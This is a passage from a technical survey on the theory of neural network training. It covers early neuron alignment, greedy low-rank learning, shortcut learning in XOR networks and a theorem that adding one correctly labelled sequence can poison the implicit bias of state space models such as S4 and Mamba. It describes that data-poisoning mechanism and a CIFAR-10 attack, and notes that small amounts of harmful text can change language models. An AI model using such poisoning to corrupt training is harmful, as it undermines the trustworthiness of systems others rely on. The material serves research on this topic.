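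In a related setting, the straight boundary does reduce accuracy. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one high and one low, for which the best possible boundary is bent. They prove that gradient flow with fixed output weights and unlimited data aligns every neuron with the horizontal direction and learns a straight boundary. A simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimizer, learns a bent one. This version uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a weak vertical component moves the weights as far as a strong horizontal one. Under certain conditions on the clusters, a bent boundary of this kind has a strictly lower test error than the straight one. They simplify the loss to make the proof tractable, but their experiments with ordinary losses show the same difference, so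 changing the optimizer is a plausible remedy here.

### How far early alignment extends

Early alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, give a regression example with three points close to (−1, 1), (0, 0.1) and (1, 1). Two neurons can fit this V shape exactly. But from small starting weights, all the neurons that matter align in one direction, and the network ends at the best straight line, which is nearly flat at a height of about 0.7. Adding neurons doesn't help, even in the limit of infinite width. Well-known proofs that very wide networks reach zero loss don't apply here because they assume, for example, a smooth activation function, which ensures that the neurons continue to cover all directions.

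The same failure to fit can be useful when the labels are noisy. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) trained a network of 10,000 neurons on a noisy linear rule with five input dimensions. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, the network fitted the noise and did badly on new data. With more, it stopped at a solution close to ordinary least squares, with a test loss close to the noise level. Stopping there counts as a failure under the definition used for local minima, since a lower training loss was available, but it made the network's predictions better.

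It is less clear how small the starting weights must be. Lyu and colleagues prove only that some sufficiently small scale exists. Boursier and Flammarion give an explicit bound that doesn't depend on the network's width but does depend on the data, in ways they can't yet describe in general. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) shows that, on well-separated data, alignment time grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. But the proof needs starting weights that shrink exponentially with that number, far below anything used in practice. The result also requires any two inputs with the same label to point in broadly similar directions, which rules out the two hints near the boundary.

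Alignment doesn't require infinitely small steps. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that it occurs with ordinary gradient steps when a ReLU network learns a linear function. In experiments with SGD on one example at a time, *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that neurons align before the network fits the data, and that the starting weights predict each neuron's eventual share of the output. The theory has a larger gap for deeper networks. Researchers have observed early alignment in more complex networks, but according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), extending the proofs to ReLU networks with more than two layers seems to be "widely open".

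## One correctly labelled sequence that stops a sequence model from generalising

A single correctly labelled training example can make a sequence model's outputs on new inputs wrong, whereas the three added points reduced a network's margin without necessarily changing its accuracy on new inputs. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2025) proved this for structured state space models in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*. These models are building blocks of networks such as S4 and Mamba, and researchers regard them as an efficient alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

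### The model, the teacher and the student

A state space model reads a sequence one number at a time and updates a state of d numbers, which starts at zero:

s(t) = A·s(t−1) + B·x(t)

y(t) = C·s(t)

Here x(t) is the input at step t and y(t) is the output. The matrix A is diagonal, so each of its entries, a₁ to a_d, multiplies one number in the state at every step. An entry of 0.5 halves what that number remembers, and an entry of 1 preserves it forever. An input that arrived k steps before the end therefore reaches the output multiplied by

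r(k) = c₁b₁a₁ᵏ + … + c_d·b_d·a_dᵏ

The values r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on make up the impulse response, which determines the model's output on every sequence of every length.

As in the experiments on local minima, a fixed teacher labels the data and a larger student trains on those labels. Each sequence's label is the teacher's output at the last step of the sequence. The student's generalisation error over length k is the largest gap between the student's and teacher's impulse responses at lags 0 to k − 1. In this section, the good solution is a student whose impulse response matches the teacher's at every lag, including lags longer than any training sequence.

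In the main theorem, the teacher's response is d at lag 0 and 1 at every later lag, so it adds up all its earlier inputs with equal weight. Training changes only the student's d diagonal entries, a₁, …, a_d, and keeps every b and c at 1. The student's response is therefore always d at lag 0, like the teacher's, and a₁ᵏ + … + a_dᵏ at each later lag k. A student with one entry at 1 and the rest at 0 matches the teacher exactly.

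### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Suppose the student has eight entries and the only training sequence is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which the teacher labels 1. The student fits it perfectly whenever a₁⁶ + … + a₈⁶ = 1, and many students satisfy this. The table gives the responses of three of them, calculated from the formula.

| Student's entries | Lag 1 | Lag 6 (the training sequence) | Lag 12 | Lag 24 |
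|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1, the rest at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two at 0.891, the rest at 0 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| All eight at 0.707 | 5.66 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.002 |

All three have zero training loss, but the second and third gradually forget what they have read.

Adding more training sequences of the same length doesn't rule out every bad solution. In *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) proved that if the student's dimension d exceeds the training length, some student has zero loss over all sequences of that length but an arbitrarily large error on slightly longer ones. This is possible because the weights can set the first d values of the student's impulse response freely.

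They also proved that gradient flow avoids such students under certain conditions. If B starts equal to the transpose of C, as it nearly does when the initial weights are tiny and random, the two stay equal throughout training. The products b_j·c_j are then never negative, so after rescaling they can be treated as probabilities attached to the entries a_j, and r(k) as the average of aᵏ, or the k-th moment. Enough moments determine a distribution concentrated on a few points. So if the training length is more than twice the teacher's dimension, and the teacher also has B equal to the transpose of C, a student that matches the teacher at every lag seen in training must match it at all later lags.

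This proof assumes unlimited training data, so the loss depends on every lag up to the training length. Slutzky and colleagues asked what happens with a finite training set, where some lags may not affect the loss.

### Greedy low-rank learning

Let u_k be the element that comes k steps before the end of a training sequence. It adds a_jᵏ·u_k to the output through entry a_j, so a small change in a_j changes the output in proportion to k·a_j^(k−1)·u_k. Under gradient flow on the squared error, with b and c at 1, each entry therefore moves at the rate

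da_j/dt = 2 × average of e·(u₁ + 2a_j·u₂ + 3a_j²·u₃ + …)

where e is the label minus the student's output, and the average is over the training sequences. If b and c differ from 1, the right-hand side also has a factor b_j·c_j. If the model sits inside a larger network, each sequence has an extra factor that is the same for every entry.

Every term except the first depends on the size of a_j. When the last elements of the training sequences are small, the later terms dominate, and large entries grow much faster than small ones. For the single sequence above, the rate is 12·e·a_j⁵, so an entry twice as large as another grows 32 times as fast. Suppose the two largest entries start at 0.01 and 0.0099. The difference between their values of 1/a⁴ stays constant, so when the first is close to 1, the second has reached only about 0.022, and an entry that started at 0.005 has barely moved.

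The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its non-zero entries. When training starts near zero and the entries grow one at a time, the rank rises only as far as needed to fit the data. This pattern is called greedy low-rank learning. One non-zero entry is enough to represent this teacher, so the student generalises.

The pattern also occurs outside state space models. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) studied it in models that learn a matrix as a product of other matrices. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) proves that during certain periods of training, this product is close to the best approximation of each given rank. Between these periods, training passes near saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but some direction still leads downhill. The loss then alternates between long plateaus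 and sharp drops. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that this continues throughout the training of deeper networks.

The choice of optimizer can also stop a network from learning its components one at a time. Muon, a widely used optimizer, moves a weight matrix about equally far in all of its main directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that an idealised version of Muon learns all the components of a two-layer linear network at once, while gradient flow learns them one by one. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the noise from small batches restores one-at-a-time learning under Muon. In the state space model, a training example stops one-at-a-time learning without a change of optimizer.

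### What the special sequence does

Slutzky and colleagues call a sequence "special" if its last elements are relatively large. In the theorem, it is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), with the 1 one step before the end. The teacher labels this 1 as well, and the label is correct. When training uses both sequences, the rate becomes

da_j/dt = 6·e₁·a_j⁵ + e₂

where e₁ = 1 − (a₁⁶ + … + a₈⁶) is the error on the original sequence and e₂ = 1 − (a₁ + … + a₈) is the error on the special one.

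The new term, e₂, pushes every entry equally, regardless of the entry's size. When all the entries are near 0.01, it is more than a billion times as strong as the old term, so the entries rise together until each is about 1/8. Their sum is then close to 1, and the push nearly vanishes. At this point, which is close to a saddle point, the student fits the special sequence almost perfectly but outputs nearly zero on the original one.

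From here, the a_j⁵ term slowly amplifies the differences between entries. If one entry is far enough ahead, it still outgrows the others and the student still generalises. If the two largest entries are nearly tied, they grow together. If they are exactly tied and the other six are smaller and equal to one another, training can reach only one zero-loss solution, with two entries at 0.891 and six at −0.130. Its response is 1 at lags 1 and 6, so it fits both training sequences. But its response is 1.69 at lag 2 and 0.5 at lag 12, while the teacher's is 1 at both.

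An exact tie would also ruin training on the original sequence alone, so the theorem needs a near tie. For example, suppose the largest entry starts at 0.001, the second starts smaller by one part in 100 million, and the other six start at half that size. On the original sequence alone, the first entry approaches 1 while the second stops at about 0.07, which gives a fairly good student. With the special sequence added, a calculation from the equations above shows that the two entries end within about 0.001 of each other, and the student forgets. With the 1% lead in the earlier example, the first entry would pull away in both cases.

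Adding a third correctly labelled sequence, whose only non-zero element is a 1 two steps before the end, would rule out the bad solution. Fitting it perfectly requires a₁² + … + a₈² = 1. Together with the condition on the sixth powers, this forces one entry to be 1 or −1 and the rest to be 0, and the special sequence then fixes the sign. So every student that fits all three sequences is good, although this doesn't prove that training finds one. The result is consistent with the guarantee of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues, which applies once the data constrain every lag. The theorem's training set, in which the special sequence prevents generalisation, leaves most lags unconstrained.

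### The theorem and the measured errors

Theorem 1 covers training sequences of odd length κ, with κ at least 7, and students with d at least 8. The training set contains only the sequence with a 1 in first place. For any error ε above zero and any test length k of at least κ + 2, the theorem states that there is an open set of starting weights from which both of these hold:

- Trained on the original sequence alone, the student reaches zero training loss, with an error of at most ε over lengths up to k.
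- Trained with the special sequence added, it again reaches zero training loss, but its error over length k is at least the smaller of 0.1 and (1/(9d))·(1 − 0.6^(1/(κ−1))).

For κ = 7 and d = 8, the second bound is (1/72) × 0.0816, or about 0.001, an error that would hardly matter in practice. The theorem is still informative because the first error can be made arbitrarily small while the second can't. The proof is difficult because paths that start close together can separate exponentially fast, so it has to show that training leaves the saddle point before a near tie grows into a large difference.

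Simulations and experiments gave errors much larger than the bound. Slutzky and colleagues scaled the errors so that a student that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| Setting | Special sequences in the training set | Error without them | Error with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 1 of 2 | 0.00127 | 0.0501 |
| A, B and C all trained | 10 of 18 | 0.194 | 16.62 |
| Model followed by a non-linear network | 20 of 40 | 0.00164 | 0.0545 |

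The first failure is larger than the scaled figure of 0.0501 suggests. The teacher's largest response in that setting is 10, so the unscaled gap is about 0.5, while the correct response at every lag after the first is 1. The theorem guarantees only 0.0009 for that student. In the second setting, the student does far worse than one that always outputs zero.

The minority share λ again doesn't measure the disruption, but special sequences made up at least half of each of these training sets. In the first two settings, the experimenters also imitated the theorem by choosing starting weights whose two leading entries were only about 0.000000015 apart. When they repeated the experiments with longer sequences and larger students, the special sequences multiplied the error by about 5, 10 and 2, compared with 39, 86 and 33 in the table.

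The special sequence also makes training faster. In the setting of the theorem, Slutzky and colleagues followed gradient flow to time 10¹¹ on the original sequence alone, but only to time 10⁴ with the special one added. Tiny entries grow extremely slowly under the a_j⁵ term, but the equal push makes them larger almost at once. A fast drop in the training loss is therefore not evidence that the student is approaching the good solution.

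In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adding 500 altered but correctly labelled images to 45,000 originals cut an S4 network's accuracy on ten targeted test images from 70% to 10%, while validation accuracy stayed at 72% or higher. This is weaker evidence about greedy learning than the controlled experiments provide, because the test doesn't show that the S4 network failed because its entries grew together. Researchers had also shown in 2018 that correctly labelled images could disrupt other kinds of neural network. Small amounts of harmful text can change language models too, but no teacher guarantees that those examples are correctly labelled.

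### Can a fixed preference explain generalisation?

Slutzky and colleagues argue that their theorem counts against two common explanations of why trained networks generalise. One is that training picks the simplest solution that fits the data, by some measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the data. Suppose this is true, and the good student is the simplest one that fits the original sequence. The good student also fits the special sequence, because the label is correct. Adding that sequence can only rule out students, so the good one should still be the simplest that fits, but training finds a different one.

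The eight-entry example shows this with an ordinary measure, the sum of the squared entries. The good student has a sum of 1, the lowest possible for any student that fits the original sequence. With the special sequence added, training from a tie ends at a sum of about 1.69, although the good student still fits both sequences.

This argument has a small gap, because the student trained on the original sequence is only a near copy of the teacher and so doesn't fit the special sequence exactly. The argument might not apply to a measure of simplicity that changes sharply between nearly identical students, but such a measure would hardly be natural.

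The other explanation is the volume hypothesis, which holds that training finds good solutions because most weight settings that fit the data generalise well. Adding a correctly labelled example removes bad solutions and keeps every exact copy of the teacher. If good solutions were already the majority, the new example should make them a larger majority.

In the theorem's setting, though, good solutions may never have been the majority of those that fit the data. If we drew the eight entries uniformly at random between −1 and 1 and kept only the students that fit the original sequence, almost all of them would have several large entries. Gradient flow finds the good student because of the path it takes from its starting point near zero.

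Other work suggests that whether the volume hypothesis holds depends on the network and the amount of data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, compared gradient descent with guessing random weights until some fit the training data. For models that learn a matrix as a product, they proved that guessed solutions generalise no better than chance as the model gets wider, but generalise better as it gets deeper. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, and estimated the accuracy of typical solutions that fit the training data. On handwritten digits with 30 training images, a typical solution was 28.5% accurate and gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The theorem of Slutzky and colleagues uses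 one or two examples, and the volume hypothesis is already weakest with so little data.

More correctly labelled data usually helps. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that solutions learned from all 60,000 MNIST digits also fit a 1% sample of them, but training on the sample never finds those solutions. In the sample's loss landscape, they occupy a much smaller volume than the poor solutions that training does find. Adding data shrinks nearly every region of low loss, but shrinks the regions containing poor solutions faster. The special sequence is an exception to this pattern. One exception is enough to refute a rule meant to hold for every training set, but not the weaker claim that training usually favours simple or common solutions.

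Nobody knows how often such exceptions occur. The theorem guarantees the failure for an open set of starting weights, so a small enough change to them doesn't undo it, but Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the set may be tiny. The theorem also requires a particular teacher and a diagonal matrix A. Their extensions cover teachers of higher dimension, as well as students whose B and C are trained at a much lower learning rate than A. Most of the theory and the controlled experiments start near zero, while modern state space models use starting weights designed to stop the gradient from vanishing. Larger starting entries would weaken the constant push's advantage over the other terms.

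The theory doesn't yet cover Mamba, which Slutzky and colleagues leave to future work. Early results suggested that Mamba handled longer sequences well. But according to *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), later studies found that it often fails on many language tasks when sequences are longer than those in training. These failures occur without deliberately added special sequences, so they may have a different cause. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) tried 100 extra training steps in which Mamba-2 models started from random states instead of zero. This slightly helped the model with 370 million weights but didn't help the 780-million and 1.3-billion models, probably because the random states were too unlike those the models reach when processing text.

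## A network that learns a linear shortcut instead of an exclusive-or rule

The theorem about state space models requires a special training sequence and nearly tied starting weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a failure without either condition, for a network that starts from random weights and is trained on ordinary random examples, most of which contain a shortcut. With high probability, the network ends up using only the shortcut.

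In the linear classifier, the weights on the animal and the background initially grew at almost the same rate. Here the signal is a combination of two features that the network must learn to compute in its hidden layer, so it initially learns the shortcut much faster.

### The rule and the shortcut

Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label y is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, so y = −x₁x₂. This is the exclusive-or rule, or XOR. Knowing only one of these two numbers doesn't help predict the label, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share 1−λ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, so λ is again the minority share. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

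In this section, the good solution is a network that applies the XOR rule to every input. Four hidden units are enough:

f(x) = σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂)

σ is the ordinary ReLU. If an input begins (+1, −1), the first unit outputs 2 and the other three output zero, so f is +2. If it begins (+1, +1), only the third unit is active, so f is −2. Every example has a margin of 2, whatever the value of x₃.

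The shortcut is even easier to represent, since σ(x₃) − σ(−x₃) = x₃. Like a classifier that uses only the background, this network has an average accuracy of 1−λ and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

The better solution, the four-unit network, can reach a lower training loss than a network that uses only x₃. With λ = 0.01, a network that uses only x₃ can't get the average logistic loss below 0.056, however large its weights are, while scaling up the four-unit network brings the loss as close to zero as we like. The remaining question is whether training finds the four-unit solution in time.

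### Learning the rule without the shortcut

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out how quickly a network learns XOR when x₃ is just more noise. The network has p neurons and averages their outputs:

f(x) = (1/p)·(a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_pσ(w_p·x))

SGD on the logistic loss trains the input weights w and the output weights a together. Each step draws a fresh batch of random examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise.

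Glasgow proved that for large d, the average loss gets close to zero after about d·polylog(d) examples, where polylog(d) is a fixed power of log d. Training takes at most C·log(d)/η steps, where η is the step size and C is a constant.

This result is close to the best possible, because SGD from random weights treats all directions in the input space alike, and any method that does so needs about d examples, up to powers of log d. Kernel methods, which only fit weights to a fixed set of features, need about d² examples to learn XOR, or about a million when d = 1,000.

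The proof has two stages. At first the network is small and its neurons develop almost independently. In some of them, the weights on x₁ and x₂ grow exponentially. Neurons with large signal weights then develop large output weights, and each kind of weight speeds up the other's growth. These neurons soon outweigh the rest, so only a small fraction of the neurons need to learn the signal.

### The theorem

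LaBonte and Muthukumar add the shortcut to this setting. Their Theorem 3.2 makes the following assumptions:

- λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows.
- The starting weights have size θ, which is smaller than a certain power of 1/log d.
- The step size η is much smaller than 1/log³ d.
- Each batch contains more than d examples times a power of log d, and more still if θ is very small.
- The width p is larger than a power of log d but no larger than a power of d.

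At the end of the training period the theorem covers, the network's accuracy is, with high probability, at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. As d grows, these accuracies approach 1 and 0. The network has far more than the four neurons the XOR rule requires, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure.

These conditions describe a limit, so they give no cut-off for λ at any particular d. The powers of log d are also very large. Taken literally for d = 1,000,000, the constants in the proof would require starting weights below about 10⁻¹⁷ and batches of more than about 10⁴⁷ examples. These requirements probably come from how the proof bounds its errors, since simulations with starting weights of size 0.01 and batches of 5,000 examples show similar behaviour.

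With large batches and small steps, SGD follows the exact gradient closely. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that smaller batches and larger learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts, and proves this for linear models. Exact gradient descent lacks this benefit and may even increase reliance on shortcuts. The theorem may therefore describe one of the less favourable ways to train.

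### A head start of √d

A single neuron in a network with d = 10,000, θ = 0.01 and λ = 0.01 illustrates where the head start comes from. Each of its input weights starts at around 0.0001. While the network's output is near zero, all examples influence training equally, as in the early alignment that Lyu and colleagues studied.

The neuron is active on about half of the examples. Among these, x₃ agrees with the label in a share 1−λ and disagrees in a share λ, so the weight on x₃ grows at the rate

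a·½·((1−λ) − λ) = a·(½ − λ)

where a is the neuron's output weight. Every active example contributes to this push.

The gradient for the weights on x₁ and x₂ is almost zero because most examples cancel out. Every input has a counterpart that is identical except that x₁ and x₂ both have the opposite sign. The two inputs have the same label, so their contributions to the gradient for these weights have opposite signs. The contributions cancel exactly unless flipping x₁ and x₂ switches the neuron on or off. In this example, the noise coordinates contribute about 0.01 to the neuron's input, while x₁ and x₂ contribute about 0.0001, so the flip switches the neuron on or off for about 1% of inputs. In general, this share is about 1/√d.

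The paper's gradient formulas give growth rates for the neuron's weights per unit of training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If the neuron's signal weight (its weight in the correct XOR direction) starts at 0.0001, it initially grows at a rate of about 0.00004. The weight on x₃ grows at 0.0049, about 120 times as fast.

The shortcut can take over only after each neuron's weight on x₃ has the same sign as its output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight and a positive weight on x₃ raises the output when x₃ = +1, as the shortcut requires. The starting signs are random, so about half of the neurons begin with the wrong sign on x₃. But these weights are only about θ/√d in size, and a gradient of about θ/2 pushes them toward the correct sign, so they change sign almost at once. The proof allows about √(log d/d)/η steps for this.

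After that, the weight on x₃, w₃, grows exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that it increases at the rate (½ − λ)(|w₃| + θ). The signal weight also grows exponentially at this stage, at a slightly lower rate (about 0.40 against 0.49 in the example). Nothing is slowing its growth yet, but it started about √d times smaller. After 5 units of time, w₃ has reached about 0.1, while the signal weight is still below 0.001.

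This stage lasts about log log d/η steps. By the end, x₃ outweighs everything else in each neuron on typical inputs, and the network's answer is the sign of x₃.

### How the shortcut holds back the signal

From this point, the network's output is roughly γ·x₃ for some positive number γ. Majority examples have margin γ and minority examples have margin −γ. The weight on x₃ now changes at the rate

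w₃·(1 − λ − ψ(γ)), with ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

ψ(γ) is the probability that the network assigns to the label that x₃ suggests, and 1−λ is how often that label is correct. The weight on x₃ therefore keeps growing for as long as the network is less confident in the shortcut than it should be. Growth slows as the two numbers approach each other.

Meanwhile, the signal weight almost stops growing. The majority examples are saturated, so their contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−γ). The cancellation also becomes almost complete, because x₃ now determines whether each neuron is active, and flipping x₁ and x₂ rarely changes that. The proof bounds both effects by factors that shrink exponentially as the spurious weight grows. Over the whole stage, the signal weight grows from about θ/√d by a factor of at most a power of log d, so it remains tiny when d is large.

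The network misclassifies the minority examples, so each still contributes to the gradient at almost full strength, and its contribution favours the signal. The condition on λ keeps these examples too rare to outweigh the majority. The proof follows training until γ reaches about log log d, when each majority example's contribution has fallen to about 1/log d. If λ is much smaller than 1/log d, the minority's combined contribution is still smaller than the majority's at that point, so the weight on x₃ keeps growing throughout. Only this step requires λ to shrink as d grows. The earlier stages work for any fixed λ below ½.

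The theorem covers only about (log d/log log d + log(1/θ))/η training steps. The first term is the time needed to reach a margin of γ = log log d. Growth slows as γ rises, so reaching a margin of γ takes time in proportion to e^γ/γ, which is log d/log log d for this γ. The second term allows for the time that small starting weights need to grow.

LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this as the point when the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. The numbers of examples agree to within powers of log d. But if θ is a power of 1/log d, as in Glasgow's theorem, the number of steps is smaller than log(d)/η by a factor of about log log d. Much smaller starting weights would close this gap but require larger batches. In either case, the theorem does not cover what happens if training continues.

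The theorem also has a narrow scope. The network has one hidden layer, the data contain one signal and one shortcut, and every input is +1 or −1, which makes it possible to write the gradients in closed form. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* extends Glasgow's analysis to inputs drawn from a bell curve, where many examples lie very close to the boundary between the classes. That paper studies XOR without the shortcut, but its methods might help extend the theorem.

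### When the minority share stays fixed

In real data, the minority share doesn't shrink as inputs get longer. If λ is fixed, the weight on x₃ eventually stops growing, because the network's confidence in the shortcut catches up with the shortcut's reliability. This happens when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ, or

γ\* = ln((1−λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.01, γ\* is about 4.6. The network then assigns probability 0.99 to the label that x₃ indicates, which matches how often that label is correct.

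At this fixed point, the majority makes up a share 1−λ of the examples, each pulling with strength λ, and the minority makes up a share λ, each pulling with strength 1−λ. Each group's total pull is therefore λ(1−λ). The two groups pull the weight on x₃ in opposite directions, so their pulls cancel and that weight stops growing. Both groups pull towards the signal, so those pulls add up to 2λ(1−λ).

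With no shortcut, the corresponding figure at the start of training is ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the pull towards the signal by 4λ(1−λ), which is 0.36 for λ = 0.1, 0.04 for λ = 0.01 and 0.004 for λ = 0.001. The signal still grows, but more slowly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with d = 100, ten neurons, a step size of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. When λ was large enough, the weights on x₃ rose exponentially and then fell, and several neurons learned the signal at around step 500. The neurons split into two groups, one with large signal weights and small weights on x₃, and the other with the reverse. More neurons were in the signal group when λ was larger, but the network still kept some of the shortcut.

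They also tracked the margins of the two groups in a network with 50 neurons. At small λ, the minority margin was strongly negative, a mirror image of the majority margin, as in the proof. At larger λ, it eventually became positive and the network classified both groups perfectly. These runs are illustrative and have no error bars.

The reason the weights on x₃ fall is less clear. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that they may overshoot the fixed point and then shrink, allowing the signal to grow. But in their own analysis of a simplified version, the weight on x₃ approaches the fixed point from below and never passes it when there is no signal, while a growing signal pushes it back down. So the signal's growth probably causes the fall, rather than the other way around.

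### How long the signal takes to catch up

That simplified version follows a single neuron with one signal weight and one spurious weight. Its output weight always has the same size as its spurious weight, which is nearly true of the neurons in the theorem. Suppose the spurious weight has already reached its fixed point, √γ\*, and the signal weight is still small. Lemma 5.1 states that the signal weight then grows exponentially at the rate

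R = 2λ(1−λ)·γ\*

The first part of this formula is the combined pull of the two groups, and γ\* is the square of the output weight. If the signal weight starts at s₀, it equals the spurious weight after a time of

τ\* = ln(√γ\*/s₀)/R

In this model, the minority margin is proportional to the signal weight minus the spurious weight, so the neuron begins to classify minority examples correctly at the crossing. The table gives the crossing times for s₀ = 0.01, calculated from the lemma.

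| Minority share λ | Fixed-point margin γ\* | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ\* | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 12.6 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 | 8,100 |

Reducing the minority share from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the crossing time about seven times as long. The signal weight's starting value has a weaker effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. With λ = 0.01, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the crossing time from 59 to 110.

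The lemma leaves out two smaller contributions to the crossing time. The spurious weight takes time to reach its fixed point, which adds about 11 or 12 units in each row of the table if the weight starts at 0.01. The growing signal also affects the margins, but this only matters shortly before the crossing and changes the time by an amount that doesn't depend on s₀.

This analysis suggests that the network in the theorem would eventually learn the rule too. If λ is below 1/log d and the signal weight starts at about θ/√d, the crossing time is much longer than the period the proof covers. The theorem and the lemma are therefore compatible, because the network relies on the shortcut throughout that period and would learn the signal long afterwards.

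The lemma depends on several simplifications. The full proof only gives an upper limit on how fast the signal weight can grow, but the simplified version assumes that it grows about that fast, which favors the signal. The simplified version also has a single neuron learn both features, while in the simulations different neurons learn them.

The formula breaks down when the shortcut is weak. As λ rises towards 0.5, γ\* and R both tend to zero, so the crossing time is shortest near λ = 0.2 and then rises again, to about 21 at λ = 0.4. A nearly useless shortcut shouldn't delay the signal that much, and at λ = 0.5 Glasgow's theorem guarantees that the network learns XOR. This happens because the model ties the output weight to the spurious weight, so a neuron with a tiny spurious weight can hardly learn. The crossing times are more useful as a guide to how the delay grows for small λ than as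 predictions for a real network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis for fixed λ open. They propose studying the infinite-width limit and following the whole distribution of neurons, but expect that adapting their methods won't be easy.

### Experiments with harder rules

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already reported much of this behaviour in experiments. The experiments used two families of rules, parities and staircases, with the signal and the shortcut depending on separate sets of ±1 coordinates. A parity is the product of the coordinates in its set, and its degree is the number of coordinates. XOR is a parity of degree 2 with the sign reversed, and x₃ alone is a parity of degree 1. A staircase depends on whether a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is negative. Staircases are much easier to learn than parities of the same degree, because each term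 helps the network learn the next.

A typical run trained a network of 100 neurons on fresh examples with a minority share of 0.1. The signal was a parity of degree 10, and the shortcut was a parity of degree 4. LaBonte and Muthukumar relate their results to four of the findings, with stronger support for some than for others.

| Finding in the experiments | Support from the XOR analysis |
|---|---|
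| Easier shortcuts slow down learning of the signal | Proved for one linear shortcut, with shrinking λ |
| The network may learn the shortcut and the signal at the same time | Follows from the proof during sign alignment; simulated for fixed λ |
| The network keeps the shortcut after learning the signal | Simulated only |
| Separate groups of neurons learn the two features | Simulated only |

The proof supports only part of the first finding, because it shows that a linear shortcut stops the network from learning XOR within a given time but doesn't compare easier and harder shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues compared them, with 30 runs for each setting. Simple shortcuts delayed learning of the signal most, and even shortcuts almost as complex as the signal delayed it noticeably. The delay depended little on the minority share until that share became small, and then rose sharply. On datasets of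 limited size, slower learning of the signal also led to worse final performance.

Even with a minority share of 0.01, the network eventually fitted the signal perfectly. This agrees with the lemma and doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a shorter period and a λ that shrinks with d.

The slowdown is also the same size in both papers. Qiu and colleagues assumed that part of the network already makes the best possible use of the shortcut, and calculated the gradient that pushes the rest of the network towards the signal. This gradient is multiplied by 4λ(1−λ), the same factor as at the fixed point in the XOR analysis. Their formula implies that the slowdown eases as the network learns the signal. At λ = 0.01, the gradient is about 25 times weaker than normal at first, but only about 5 times weaker once the signal's contribution to the margin is large.

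### Why the network keeps the shortcut

In the experiments, when the minority share was small, the network kept the shortcut even after it had learned a rule that is always right. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the output weights to predict the shortcut, and found that the hidden layer still represented it long after the network had learned that rule. The output weights attached to the shortcut also stayed large, even with a penalty on the weights.

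Their explanation starts from the loss. Let c be the signal's contribution to the margin and s the shortcut's, so majority examples have margin c + s and minority examples have margin c − s. For any finite c, the loss is lowest at a positive value of s. They write that this value falls toward zero as c grows without limit, but that training always ends before it reaches zero.

The second step appears to be a mistake. At large margins the logistic loss behaves like the exponential loss, so the best value of s is ½·ln((1−λ)/λ), as in the two-weight classifier. For λ = 0.01, the best value falls from 4.60 when the network hasn't learned the signal to a limit of 2.30 when it has learned it very well. Correcting the mistake strengthens the conclusion, because the shortcut continues to lower the training loss however well the network has learned the rule. For a minority share of 0.4, the limit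 is only 0.2, and the network in the experiments did gradually lose the shortcut at about that share.

Like the two-weight classifier, the network can keep the shortcut without making errors unless something weakens the signal, as the bush did in the example of the cow on sand.

### Separate neurons for the signal and the shortcut

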